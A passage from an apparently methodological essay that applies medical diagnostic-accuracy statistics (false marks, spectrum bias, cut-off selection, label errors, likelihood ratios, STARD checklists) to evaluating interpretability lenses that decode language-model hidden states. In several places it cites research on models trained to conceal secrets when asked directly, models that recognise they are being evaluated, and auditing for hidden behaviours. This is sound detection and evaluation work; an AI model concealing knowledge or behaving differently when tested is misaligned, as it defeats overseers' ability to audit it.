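The free-response ROC curve accounts for false marks. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a mammography study, plots the share of malignant lesions found against the average number of false marks per image. According to *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of abdominal CT scans, the vertical axis stops at 1 while the horizontal axis has no upper limit. A program can find every lesion by marking everything, but the graph will then show a high number of false marks per image.

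Each token in a top-k list can be treated as a mark. With one target per readout, a list of 100 has 99 or 100 other marks, so a plot of hit@k against k is close to a free-response curve. In the constructed example, the lens finds 80% of the targets with about 999 extra marks per readout and 60% with about 99, which would still be too many false marks per image for a mammography program to be usable.

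That comparison is too harsh, because the other words in a readout aren't necessarily false. If the target is "shark", then "ocean" may well describe something the model represents. The reference standard covers only the target, and nobody has checked the other 99 words. To count false marks properly, researchers need a limited set of words whose presence or absence they can establish for every prompt.

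A watchlist is one such set. Suppose an auditor looks for any of 50 alarming words on prompts where none of them belongs, and each word has the false-positive rates from the example. Each prompt will have an average of 2 false marks at k = 100 and 10 at k = 1,000. If the words appeared independently, 87% of harmless prompts would have at least one false mark even at k = 100. Real words occur in clusters, which lowers this percentage but leaves the average unchanged. An auditor who reports the most alarming word in a readout should therefore compare it with the most alarming word in harmless readouts. *Extracolonic Findings* does much the same with a version of the curve that scores each scan by the observer's most confident false mark.

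Free-response curves also depend on a match rule. A mark counts as correct if it falls within an acceptance radius of the lesion. *FROC Curves Without Arbitrary Scoring of Marks* points out that the choice of radius is arbitrary, which makes the curve arbitrary too, and proposes modelling how the marks scatter around the lesions instead. Scoring decoded words requires a similar choice about whether "Iberia" is close enough to "Spain", and a single curve hides that choice just as it hides the radius.

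### How clinical studies score lists of diagnoses

A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, ranked from most to least likely, and researchers score it much as they score a readout. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a language model trained for diagnosis, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AMIE's list of ten contained the final diagnosis in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for doctors working without help. AMIE ranked that diagnosis first in 29.2% of cases, compared with 15.9% for the doctors.

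The doctors had to give between three and ten diagnoses and gave a median of six, while AMIE always gave ten. When McDuff and colleagues cut AMIE's list for each case to the length of the doctor's list, AMIE scored 59.4%. Shortening a list can't add correct diagnoses, so this figure presumably comes from a different round of scoring than the 59.1% for the full lists. Either way, the extra entries explain little of AMIE's lead.

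Other studies control list length less closely. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, which gave an average of 30 diagnoses per case, with GPT-4, which gave about 15. Counting a correct answer anywhere in the list would have given GPT-3.5 almost twice as many guesses. The study also reports results for the top three diagnoses, which included the correct one in 42% of cases for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-3.5.

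In the AMIE study, a single specialist who had seen the full report compared the lists for each case with the final diagnosis. A language model also judged every entry separately. Its agreement with the specialists, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.631, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa doesn't show how often the judge accepted a wrong diagnosis, and longer lists give it more chances to do so. If it wrongly accepted 1% of entries, and its errors were independent, a list of ten wrong diagnoses would pass 10% of the time and a list of 30 would pass 26% of the time.

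Even when specialists do the grading, the result depends on the question. When they rated each list on a five-point scale, they put 54% of AMIE's lists in the top category, "DDx includes the correct diagnosis", compared with the 59% that had a match by position. Looser rules make a much bigger difference. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), three models got 28 to 32% of 104 cases right, but 65 to 71% when a diagnosis only had to belong to the correct chapter of the ICD-10, an international classification that groups diseases largely by body system. The ICD-10 has only about twenty chapters, so a list that always included a cancer and an infection would match many cases by chance.

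The AMIE study compared AMIE with doctors, with doctors using search engines and, on 70 of the cases, with GPT-4. It didn't include a base-rate list, such as the ten most common final diagnoses in the series, or a list borrowed from another patient. The comparison with doctors is the right one for deciding whether AMIE could help them. But, like the comparison of the three lenses, it compares only sensitivities, so it can't show how much a listed diagnosis should raise a doctor's suspicion.

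The missing false-positive rate would be easy to measure, because the lists already exist. Each of the 42 neurology cases could be scored against the lists from the other 41, which gives 1,722 mismatched pairs. AMIE's top-ten accuracy in neurology was 56.1%. If the mismatched lists contained the correct diagnosis 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be about 5.6. If they contained it 2% of the time, the ratio would be about 28.

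*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (2025) partly makes up for the lack of such a baseline by giving several models 104 difficult cases in stages. It scored the leading diagnosis separately from the rest of the list. The best model got the leading diagnosis right 42.2% of the time with only the symptoms and physical examination, and the best got 55.9% once basic laboratory results and imaging were added. A fixed list of common diseases would have scored the same at both stages, so the improvement must come from the details of the cases. Decoding studies can use the same design by adding information to a prompt step by step and checking whether the target's rank improves when the model has enough information to work out the target.

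## Study designs that inflate accuracy

A sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 4% are only as reliable as the prompts and labels used to measure them. Medical researchers have measured how much poor study design inflates a test's apparent accuracy, and most of the flaws they found have close counterparts in decoding studies.

### What the flaws cost in medicine

To measure the effect of a design flaw, researchers collect many studies of the same test, compare those that have the flaw with those that don't, and repeat this for many tests. They report a relative diagnostic odds ratio, which is the diagnostic odds ratio in the flawed studies divided by that in the others. A value of 1 means the flaw made no difference on average. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of these biases, draws on two such analyses. One from 1999 covered 184 studies of 218 tests, and one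 from 2006 covered 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Only one of those 487 studies had no design flaws.

| Flaw | 1999 analysis | 2006 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing known patients with a separate control group | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37), severe cases and healthy controls |
| Using different reference tests for different patients | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6, not significant |
| Interpreting the reference test with knowledge of the result under study | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | |
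| Not enrolling patients consecutively | No effect on average | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |
| Collecting data retrospectively | | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) |
| Checking only some results against the reference test | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The 4.9 comes from only five studies of two tests, one with severe inflation and one with much less, so the 3.0 is the more reliable figure.

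The lens in the last section's constructed example had an odds ratio of 36 at k = 100. If a flawed design had tripled that figure, the true odds ratio would be 12. At the same sensitivity of 60%, the false-positive rate would be 11% instead of 4%, and the likelihood ratio of a hit 5.4 instead of 15.

Recent medical reviews still find such gaps, though not always. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* pooled studies of AI systems for detecting deposits in the neck arteries. Sensitivity and specificity were both 80% in the studies with a low risk of bias, and 89% and 90% in the rest. However, only five results came from low-risk studies, and the two groups may differ in other ways. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out four studies with separate control groups barely changed the estimates.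 But the five remaining studies put the odds ratio between 69 and 1,130, a range too wide to rule out a threefold inflation.

### Easy cases and easy controls

Comparing people who clearly have a disease with people who clearly don't makes a test look more accurate than it would be in a clinic, where most patients are somewhere in between. Severe disease is easier to detect, which raises sensitivity, and healthy volunteers rarely have the other conditions that cause false positives, which raises specificity. Researchers call this distortion spectrum bias.

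Decoding studies most often inflate accuracy by using easy negatives. Suppose a lens puts "Spain" in its top 100 on 60% of prompts that involve Spain, 12% of prompts about other Mediterranean countries and 1% of prompts about computer code. Using the code prompts as negatives gives a likelihood ratio of 60, while using the prompts about other countries gives 5. Both numbers are correct, but only the second helps someone who already knows that the prompt is about southern Europe.

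Positive cases can also be too easy. Many studies keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. This is reasonable because a model that gets the answer wrong may never have worked out the intermediate word. But the remaining prompts tend to be about famous landmarks and people, which the model probably represents most clearly. If a lens finds the intermediate word on 80 of 100 correctly answered prompts and 30 of 100 incorrectly answered ones, the study will report 80%. Someone monitoring a model in use doesn't know which answers are correct, and would see hits on 55% of the same mix of prompts.

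Hand-picked examples are the extreme case. Gurnee and colleagues compare their three lenses on six prompts that they say they chose to illustrate how the logit lens and the tuned lens fail. These prompts can't be used to estimate how often the two older lenses fail, but they are a reasonable way to explain the failures, and the paper measures performance on other prompts.

Selection can also make a test look worse. In the 2006 analysis, studies that enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had about half the odds ratio of studies that enrolled them by symptoms (a ratio of 0.5, with an interval from 0.3 to 0.9). This may be because the clearest cases, both sick and healthy, never needed a referral. Similarly, a benchmark made up of prompts on which the logit lens had failed would understate its accuracy.

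Clinical researchers can avoid this problem by enrolling every eligible patient in order of arrival, or a random sample of them. Researchers running a decoding study can write down rules for which prompts are eligible, apply them to an existing dataset and use every prompt that passes. As with control words, they should report results for near and distant negatives separately, because a single average depends on how many of each they included.

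### Choosing the cut-off on the test data

Many clinical tests produce a number, and researchers have to choose the cut-off above which it counts as positive. They often try every cut-off on their own patients, choose the one with the best Youden's index and report the accuracy at that cut-off in the same patients. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated this procedure in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, for a test whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. The typical study would report about 90% for both with 40 participants, and 86% with 200.

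Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, repeated the exercise with real data. They treated 44,503 people from 100 studies of this questionnaire as the whole population and drew 1,000 random samples for each sample size they tested. They picked the best cut-off in each sample and compared its accuracy in that sample with the accuracy of the population's best cut-off in the whole population. Sensitivity was overstated by 6.4 percentage points on average with 100 people per sample, and by 1.8 points with 1,000. Specificity stayed within 1 point of the population value.

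Sensitivity was distorted more because only 10% of the people had major depression. A sample of 100 contains about ten people with depression, so moving the cut-off to detect one more of them raises sensitivity by about ten percentage points. Small numbers of cases are common in this field. According to a review that Levis and colleagues cite, the median study of depression screening had 194 participants and about 20 cases.

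The same arithmetic applies to choosing a layer. If a layer's true hit rate is $p$, its measured rate on $n$ prompts typically differs from $p$ by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 11 points with 20 prompts and 3.5 points with 200. If all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 50% and their errors are independent, the best layer will score about 73% on average with 20 prompts and about 57% with 200. Neighbouring layers have similar readouts, so the real inflation would be smaller, but also choosing among several values of k and several word lists would increase it.

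The permutation test on the best layer, described earlier, gives a valid p-value after such a search, but it doesn't correct the success rate. A paper can therefore report a valid p-value of 0.01 alongside a success rate that is fifteen percentage points too high.

Leeflang and colleagues tested statistical corrections, such as smoothing the ROC curve or assuming a particular distribution of test results. The corrections reduced the bias but did worse when their assumptions were wrong. Decoding studies can more simply test on new prompts, which are easy to produce. Gong and colleagues chose the layers for Concept Lens before running the 2,400 test prompts, based on geometric properties of the lens and how long its readouts persist. They also set the method's internal weights using single-token words, while the test concepts all have several tokens.

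Fixing one analysis choice in advance doesn't prevent others from inflating accuracy. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* took its layers from earlier work but compared many word lists on the same prompts, so the accuracy of the best-scoring list needs to be confirmed on new prompts.

### Judges who know the answer and misses nobody checks

Incorporation bias occurs when a diagnostic test's result helps decide who is classified as having the disease. For example, an auditor sees "fake" in a J-lens readout, rereads the transcript with this in mind and labels it as one where the model suspected it was being tested. The readout then agrees with the label partly because it influenced the label.

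Accuracy can also be inflated when the person judging one result knows the other. A judge who knows that the target is "Spain" may accept "a warm country with a long coastline", though someone asked to name the country from that description probably wouldn't say Spain. The effect appears modest in medicine (1.3 in the table), but clinical reference tests usually leave less room for interpretation than a free-text description does.

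Concept Lens gives an idea of how much an answer key can help, although there it helped the decoder and not a judge. The method's success rate was 23.1 to 61.9%, depending on the model, when it had to propose its own phrases, and at least 80.2% when Gong and colleagues supplied the right phrase to test the scoring step alone. Quoting the higher figure as the method's success rate would overstate its accuracy.

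Partial verification means checking only some test results against the reference standard, usually the positive ones. Surgeons biopsy only suspicious lumps, and interpretability researchers similarly investigate only striking readouts. Suppose the lens from the constructed example runs on 1,000 prompts, 100 of which contain the target, and a researcher checks every hit but only a tenth of the misses.

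| | All prompts | Checked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hits with the target | 60 | 60 |
| Hits without it | 36 | 36 |
| Misses with the target | 40 | 4 |
| Misses without it | 864 | 86.4 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 94% |
| Specificity | 96% | 71% |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 36 | 36 |

The lens now seems to find nearly every word because the researcher never checked most of its misses. Measured sensitivity rises, specificity falls, and the two errors cancel in the odds ratio. This may be why neither clinical analysis found a consistent effect of partial verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that a relative odds ratio near 1 can hide opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity. The researcher can easily correct the error if they chose which misses to check at random and recorded the fraction checked. Here, multiplying both counts of checked misses by ten restores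 the left-hand column.

Checking hits and misses in different ways causes a separate bias, with relative odds ratios of 2.2 and 1.6 in the two analyses. A decoding study would have this problem if it checked each hit with a careful intervention but accepted each miss based on the prompt's label.

### Four ways to decide what a hidden state contains

All these calculations assume that someone knows which hidden states contain the target. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference standard without errors. Decoding studies can use one of four reference standards, but none is free of errors.

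| Reference standard | Case with the target | Case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic | The correct answer depends on Spain | The correct answer depends on another country |
| Behaviour on the separate steps | The model also names Spain when asked directly | The model names another country, or none |
| Injection | The researcher adds a vector for "Spain" | The same run without the added vector |
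| Training | A model trained to keep the word "gold" secret | The same model before that training |

Most studies, including the lens comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, use the logic of the task to infer which intermediate concept the model needs. But the model may solve the task differently from the researcher and not need that concept. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) calls it a shortcut when a model can answer correctly after seeing only part of the question. For example, a model that completes "The capital of the country is" with "Paris" would get the answer right for the country with the Eiffel Tower without using the mention of the tower. The paper excludes questions prone to such shortcuts and cases where the model writes out the intermediate answer first.

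A simple version of this check is to delete the landmark, or the words "the country where", and see whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does, there is good reason to drop the prompt. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model took the expected step, because a general association with Spain could still lead it straight to Madrid.

Asking a model about each step of a question separately shows which facts it can recall. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* pairs each combined question with a question for each of its two facts. If a model can't name the country where the Sagrada Familia is, there is little reason to expect "Spain" in its hidden states. If it answers "Portugal", the target should be "Portugal". These questions also produce better negatives than shuffled targets do, since the prompt stays the same and only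 what the model has learned differs. But a model that retrieves a fact when asked for it directly may not retrieve it while answering the combined question.

When researchers inject a vector into a model's activations, they know exactly what they added, where and how strongly. Laboratories check blood tests in a similar way, by adding a measured amount of a substance to a sample and seeing how much of it the test detects. Researchers can weaken the injected vector step by step to find the point at which the decoder no longer detects it.

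If the vector is the J-lens's own vector for "lightning", the J-lens will read "lightning", which is pure incorporation bias. Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors without the J-lens, by recording the hidden state just before Claude answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. These vectors provide a more independent test. A combination of 16 J-lens vectors accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of their variance, so most of the concept, as measured this way, lies outside what the J-lens reads well.

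An injected concept can also be easy to decode because researchers often add it at many positions and at a strength that the model may never produce by itself. Sometimes the concept is present even in the run without injection. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and "elephant" appeared near the top of the J-lens readout before they had injected anything.

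Training a model to have a known property avoids guessing about how it solves a task. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained three kinds of model, each with a different secret. The secrets are a keyword such as "gold", a hidden instruction that the model follows and that appears in encoded form in its prompt, and the user's gender. All three kinds conceal their secrets when asked directly. A model without the secret supplies the negative examples. But the label applies to the whole model, and a model trained on the keyword "gold" need not represent it at every token, so a decoder that fails to find the word at one position may be correct.

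A secret trained into a model may also be easier to find than one that arises naturally. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), which introduced the secret-keyword design, acknowledges that a single-token secret is a simple form of hidden knowledge. Even so, none of the methods it tested came close to perfect accuracy.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to have unusual behaviours in several ways, then tested the logit lens, the J-lens and two other methods on them. How easily these methods revealed a behaviour depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the model's architecture and how the training data were made. Large differences remained after they accounted for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. The behaviour was often harder to detect in models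 that had acquired it through more realistic training, or by imitating another model's outputs, than in models that had it added at the end of training. Sensitivity measured on one trained model may therefore be a poor guide to sensitivity on another, let alone on a model that developed the behaviour without being deliberately trained to.

The four standards fail in different ways, so using two is better than using one. A study of two-step prompts could require the model to pass the shortcut check and answer both separate questions, then repeat the measurement with injected concepts. If the two sensitivities differ a lot, the study should report both rather than average them.

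### How wrong labels change the results

Errors in the reference standard can push the results in either direction. Let $q$ be the share of cases labelled "present" that really contain the target, and $r$ the share of cases labelled "absent" that contain it after all. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the decoder's errors, the study will measure

$$\text{sensitivity}_{\text{measured}} = q\cdot\text{sens} + (1-q)(1-\text{spec}),$$

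$$\text{false-positive rate}_{\text{measured}} = r\cdot\text{sens} + (1-r)(1-\text{spec}).$$

For example, a study might test the lens with a true sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 4% on 200 prompts labelled "present" and 200 labelled "absent". On 50 of the "present" prompts, the model found the answer by another route, so $q$ is 0.75. On 10 of the "absent" prompts, the word was there anyway, so $r$ is 0.05. The study will measure a sensitivity of 46% and a false-positive rate of 6.8%. This makes the lens look worse than it is, with a likelihood ratio of 6.8 instead of 15.

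Label errors are more dangerous when the decoder makes the same mistakes. Suppose the 200 "absent" labels are all correct, but the model again skipped the country on 50 of the 200 prompts labelled "present", and the Spanish words in those 50 prompts still put "Spain" in the readout 60% of the time. The study will count 120 hits among the "present" prompts and 8 among the "absent" ones, the same as if every label were correct. But 30 of the 120 hits are false, so the lens has 38 false hits across the 250 prompts without the target. Its false-positive rate is 15%, rather than the 4% the study would calculate from its labels.

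| | Measured likelihood ratio | True likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling errors unrelated to the lens | 6.8 | 15 |
| Labelling errors that the lens shares | 15 | 3.9 |

Adding more prompts of the same kind won't fix either problem. Shared errors are the more likely pattern with task logic, because the same associations in the prompt influence both the researcher and the lens.

### Reporting and appraisal tools

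Medicine has two kinds of checklist for these problems. Researchers use STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) when they write up a study, and reviewers use QUADAS, a quality assessment tool, to judge how far to trust other people's studies.

The 2015 version of STARD has 30 items. Bossuyt and colleagues added several to the 2003 original, including the intended use of the test, the planned sample size and where to find the protocol. Checklists alone help only a little. After the first version appeared, studies reported an average of 1.4 more items than before. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items, which cover the datasets, the AI system and its evaluation, and algorithmic bias and fairness. This extension is for AI systems that diagnose patients, whereas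 a decoding study examines the AI system itself. The items about data still apply to a verbalizer, which may have seen prompts like the test prompts during training.

QUADAS-3 replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026. A guide from the University of Bristol lists its four areas of possible bias: the participants, the test under study, the target condition and the analysis. Reviewers first describe the ideal study for their question, then compare the real one with it. They now judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of the study as a whole (*Quadas-3*, 2026). This suits interpretability papers, which often report one result for a fixed position and a short list of candidate words, and another for a search over all positions and words.

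No one needs all 30 STARD items for a decoding study. The following list adapts the most relevant ones.

| What to report | STARD items |
|---|---|
| The claim that a hit is meant to support, and how people will use the decoder | 3, 4 |
| The source of the prompts, the rules for keeping them, and how many prompts each rule removed | 6–9, 19 |
| The decoder, layers, positions, k and match rule, and which of these the researchers chose after seeing results | 10a, 12a |
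| The reference standard, the reason for choosing it and its likely errors | 10b, 11 |
| What each judge or annotator could see | 13a, 13b |
| The treatment of unclear descriptions, refusals and targets with several tokens | 15, 16 |
| The planned number of prompts and the reason for it | 18 |
| How well the model knows the facts in the positive cases, and what the negative cases are about | 21a, 21b |
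| All four counts in the two-by-two table, with confidence intervals | 23, 24 |
| The registered plan, the prompts and the full rankings | 28, 29 |

Many decoding papers can't complete the row about the four counts because they have no prompts without the target. Registration is also unusual, though Ni and Zou's study of agents that give in to a majority shows that it is practical. A study that reports every item can still be badly biased, but readers will be able to tell.

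### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Researchers have far more control over a model than doctors have over a patient. They can change only "Sagrada Familia" to "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt and run the model again, to give each case a matched control. Gong and colleagues built their 2,400 prompts as 1,200 such pairs. Researchers can also easily apply an automated reference standard to every prompt, which removes the main excuse for partial verification. Saved hidden states also don't drop out of a study or change between tests, as patients do.

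A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, without relying on the scan. Decoding has no agreed equivalent for checking whether a hidden state contains "Spain", so researchers infer its contents from the prompt, the model's answers, an added vector or the training data.

It isn't clear what the J-lens should be expected to detect, so a study has to choose a definition before it counts hits and misses, and that choice can raise or lower the measured sensitivity. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that called for an adjective as its next word. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" appeared nowhere in the J-lens readouts of the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared in the readouts at three positions in the same passage. Claude evidently used the information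 both times. The first readout was a false negative if the lens should detect information that the model uses, but it may have been correct if the lens should detect a word that the model is ready to say.

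## Effect sizes and uncertainty

A study that avoids these biases still has to report how large its effect is and how precise the estimate is. Many papers instead report a p-value against chance, which gives neither.

### Why a small p-value says little

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some stated assumption were true, usually that there is no effect. Suppose a lens puts the target in its top 100 on 5% of prompts that involve it and on 4% of prompts that don't. A hit from this lens is almost no evidence that a prompt involves the target, because its likelihood ratio is 1.25. If these rates stay the same as prompts are added, the p-value for the difference falls from about 0.6 with 200 prompts of each kind to 0.02 with 5,000 and one in 700,000 with 20,000.

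A large observed difference can also have a high p-value when the sample is small. A lens that finds 3 of 5 targets and 0 of 5 controls has a p-value of 0.17, although 60% against 0% would be a large effect if it held up. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), writing for the American Statistical Association in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, warn that a small p-value does not imply a large effect and that a large p-value does not imply the absence of one. They also warn that a p-value near 0.05 is, by itself, only weak evidence against the assumption of no effect.

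The p-value also depends on what "chance" means. If the lens with the 5% hit rate gets 10 hits on 200 prompts, a test against a random ranking of 128,256 tokens gives a p-value below $10^{-14}$. Control words do almost as well as the targets, so the test shows only that the lens doesn't rank tokens at random.

Neuroscientists have had the same problem when decoding brain activity. *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy* (2014) points out that, with enough data, a classifier with a true accuracy of 51% will differ significantly from chance. The usual interpretation requires accuracy considerably above chance, and above what people achieve when they answer directly. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting the effect size and its interval first, then the p-value.

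### Difference, chance-corrected rate and ratio

Let $h$ be the hit rate on prompts with the target and $f$ the null rate. The table gives five effect sizes for the constructed lens, which had $h$ = 60% and $f$ = 4% at k = 100, and $h$ = 80% and $f$ = 20% at k = 1,000.

| Effect size | Formula | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | $h-f$ | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Chance-corrected rate | $(h-f)/(1-f)$ | 0.58 | 0.75 |
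| Ratio | $h/f$ | 15 | 4 |
| Ratio in bits | $\log_2(h/f)$ | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| d′ | $z(h)-z(f)$ | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The **difference**, also called Youden's index, gives the number of extra hits per prompt. It is the easiest to explain, but it doesn't show how convincing a hit is. For example, the earlier lens with rates of 96% and 40% has the same difference as the constructed one at k = 100 but a much lower ratio. The difference also can't exceed $1-f$, so a high null rate $f$ limits how large it can be.

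The **chance-corrected rate** is the hit rate minus the null rate, divided by one minus the null rate. It suits comparisons between tasks with different null rates. For example, 70% correct with four options and 80% correct with two both give 0.60. If a decoder finds the word in a fixed share of cases and otherwise hits at the null rate, the corrected rate equals that share.

This measure also equals 1 minus the negative likelihood ratio, so it shows how much a miss counts against the target's presence. It therefore strongly favours the longer list, although a hit on that list is much weaker evidence. The measure becomes unstable when the null rate is high, as it often is after a search over many layers. With a hit rate of 96%, for example, it is 0.20 if the null rate is 95% and 0.43 if the null rate is 93%.

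*A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf et al., 2022) applies the same correction to hit@k, but uses the null rate of a random ranking, which is $k/N$ for $N$ candidates. With 128,256 tokens, that rate is so small that the correction barely changes the constructed lens's scores (0.60 and 0.80), so decoding studies should use the measured null rate instead.

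The **ratio** of the hit rate on targets to the hit rate on control words is the positive likelihood ratio. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of times a hit doubles the odds that the target is present. The ratio suits claims about a particular hit, but it doesn't reflect how rarely hits occur. A lens that finds 1% of targets and 0.01% of control words has a ratio of 100, even though it misses 99% of targets.

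Like odds ratios, ratios of the hit rate to the null rate become very large when the null rate is near zero. Suppose a method scores 120 hits on 200 prompts with the target. If it also scores two false hits on 200 prompts without the target, the ratio is 60. With one false hit the ratio is 120, and with none it is undefined. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists reporting only the absolute difference as one option in that case. Adding the usual correction of 0.5 to each count would give a ratio of 241, but that value depends mostly on the number added.

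The last measure, **d′**, comes from signal detection theory. It assumes that scores with and without the target follow two bell curves of equal width, and measures the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. If the assumption held exactly, d′ would be the same at both list lengths. Here it falls from 2.0 to 1.7, which could be sampling error.

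Memory researchers have long disagreed about these measures, because their experiments also produce hits and false alarms when people say which items they recognise from an earlier list. Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity*, explain that each measure assumes a particular relation between the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The choice of measure can change the finding. In *Reward conditioning may not have an effect on category-specific memory*, effects appeared in hits minus false alarms but not in d′, and the paper recommends that future studies report both.

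*Measuring memory is harder than you think* argues that scoring yes-or-no answers on memory tests depends on the distribution of memory signals, which nobody can observe. In decoding studies, the lens gives every token a score, so researchers can plot the distributions for targets and controls instead of assuming their shape.

The difference, reported with both rates, best supports a claim that a lens recovers words the model needs. Claiming that a particular hit reveals the target needs the ratio, and claiming that a miss means the target is absent needs the chance-corrected rate. When hit rates on two tasks are far apart, changes in odds are more comparable than changes in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by 1.2, while a rise from 90% to 95% multiplies them by 2.1. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, uses log-odds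 because accuracy is about twenty points higher on one of its two test sets than on the other.

### Measures that need no cut-off

The effect sizes above all depend on k. The following measure avoids this in the same way as the AUC, but compares the target with a matched control word in the same readout:

$$A = P(\text{target above control}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie}).$$

At 0.5, the lens doesn't favour the target over words of its kind.

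Researchers who work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", use a related measure. In link prediction, a method ranks all the entities that could complete a fact, and researchers record the rank of the right one. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, note that a mean rank of 10 is excellent among a million candidates but no better than guessing among 20. They therefore compare the mean rank (MR) with its expected value under random ranking, $(N+1)/2$:

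$$\text{adjusted mean rank index} = 1-\frac{\text{MR}-1}{(N+1)/2-1}.$$

The index is 1 when the right answer always ranks first, 0 for random ranking and negative for anything worse.

The number of candidates can distort other measures too. Hoyt and colleagues compared methods by mean reciprocal rank on datasets with between 14 and about 40,000 entities. A random ranking of 14 entities scores about 0.2, while one of 40,000 scores almost zero. One method, TuckER, seemed to do better on the smallest dataset than on the largest, but adjusting for chance reversed the order. Comparisons between decoding studies have the same problem when one study ranks the target among all tokens and another ranks it among numbers only.

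However, the adjusted index makes almost any lens look better than it is when computed over a whole vocabulary. In the earlier example, a lens puts all 300 tokens for countries first, in arbitrary order. The average rank of "Spain" would be about 150 out of 128,256, which gives an index of 0.998, even though the lens doesn't distinguish between countries. If the candidates are only the target and matched countries, the index is 0. With these candidates, the index equals $2A-1$, so it contains the same information as $A$.

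Ranking tokens by score requires a stated rule for ties. Berrendorf and colleagues found published code that placed the right answer first among equal scores, code that placed it last, and code that left the order to the sorting algorithm. Under the first rule, a broken lens that gave every token the same score would rank every target first. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend averaging the best and worst possible ranks. Many tokens can share a score under a lens because many models compute in bfloat16, a number format with only 128 distinct values between 8 and 16.

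A measure without a cut-off can reverse a comparison made at one k. Suppose one lens puts the target in the top 10 on 40% of prompts, where control words almost never appear, and ranks it no better than the controls on the rest. Its $A$ is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70. Another lens puts the target in the top 10 on only 10% of prompts but ranks it above a given control 90% of the time, so its $A$ is 0.90. The first lens is better for someone who reads short lists, but the second ranks the target above controls more consistently. Ni and Zou found that the J-lens's advantage at k = 100 disappeared or reversed in two of four models when they compared ranks directly.

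The comparison group matters as much for effect sizes as it does for hits. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studied directions in hidden states that seem to show whether a model's answer is correct. Models usually endorse their correct answers, so an $A$ calculated on ordinary right and wrong answers cannot distinguish a direction that reflects correctness from one that reflects the model's own judgement. Lu therefore compared wrong answers that the model endorsed with correct answers that it rejected, for which the two explanations predict opposite rankings. The direction usually ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher, so it followed the model's judgement.

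### Intervals for the constructed example

The constructed lens's null rate comes from only 8 false hits. A Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that works reasonably well near zero, puts the true rate between 2.0% and 7.7%. The interval for the ratio comes from multiplying and dividing it by

$$\exp\!\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{TP}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{FP}-\frac{1}{n_0}}\right),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of prompts with and without the target. All intervals in the table are 95% intervals and treat the prompts as independent.

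| Effect size | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% (53–67%) | 80% (74–85%) |
| Null rate | 4% (2.0–7.7%) | 20% (15–26%) |
| Difference | 0.56 (0.48–0.63) | 0.60 (0.51–0.67) |
| Chance-corrected rate | 0.58 (0.51–0.65) | 0.75 (0.67–0.81) |
| Ratio | 15 (7.5–30) | 4 (3.0–5.3) |

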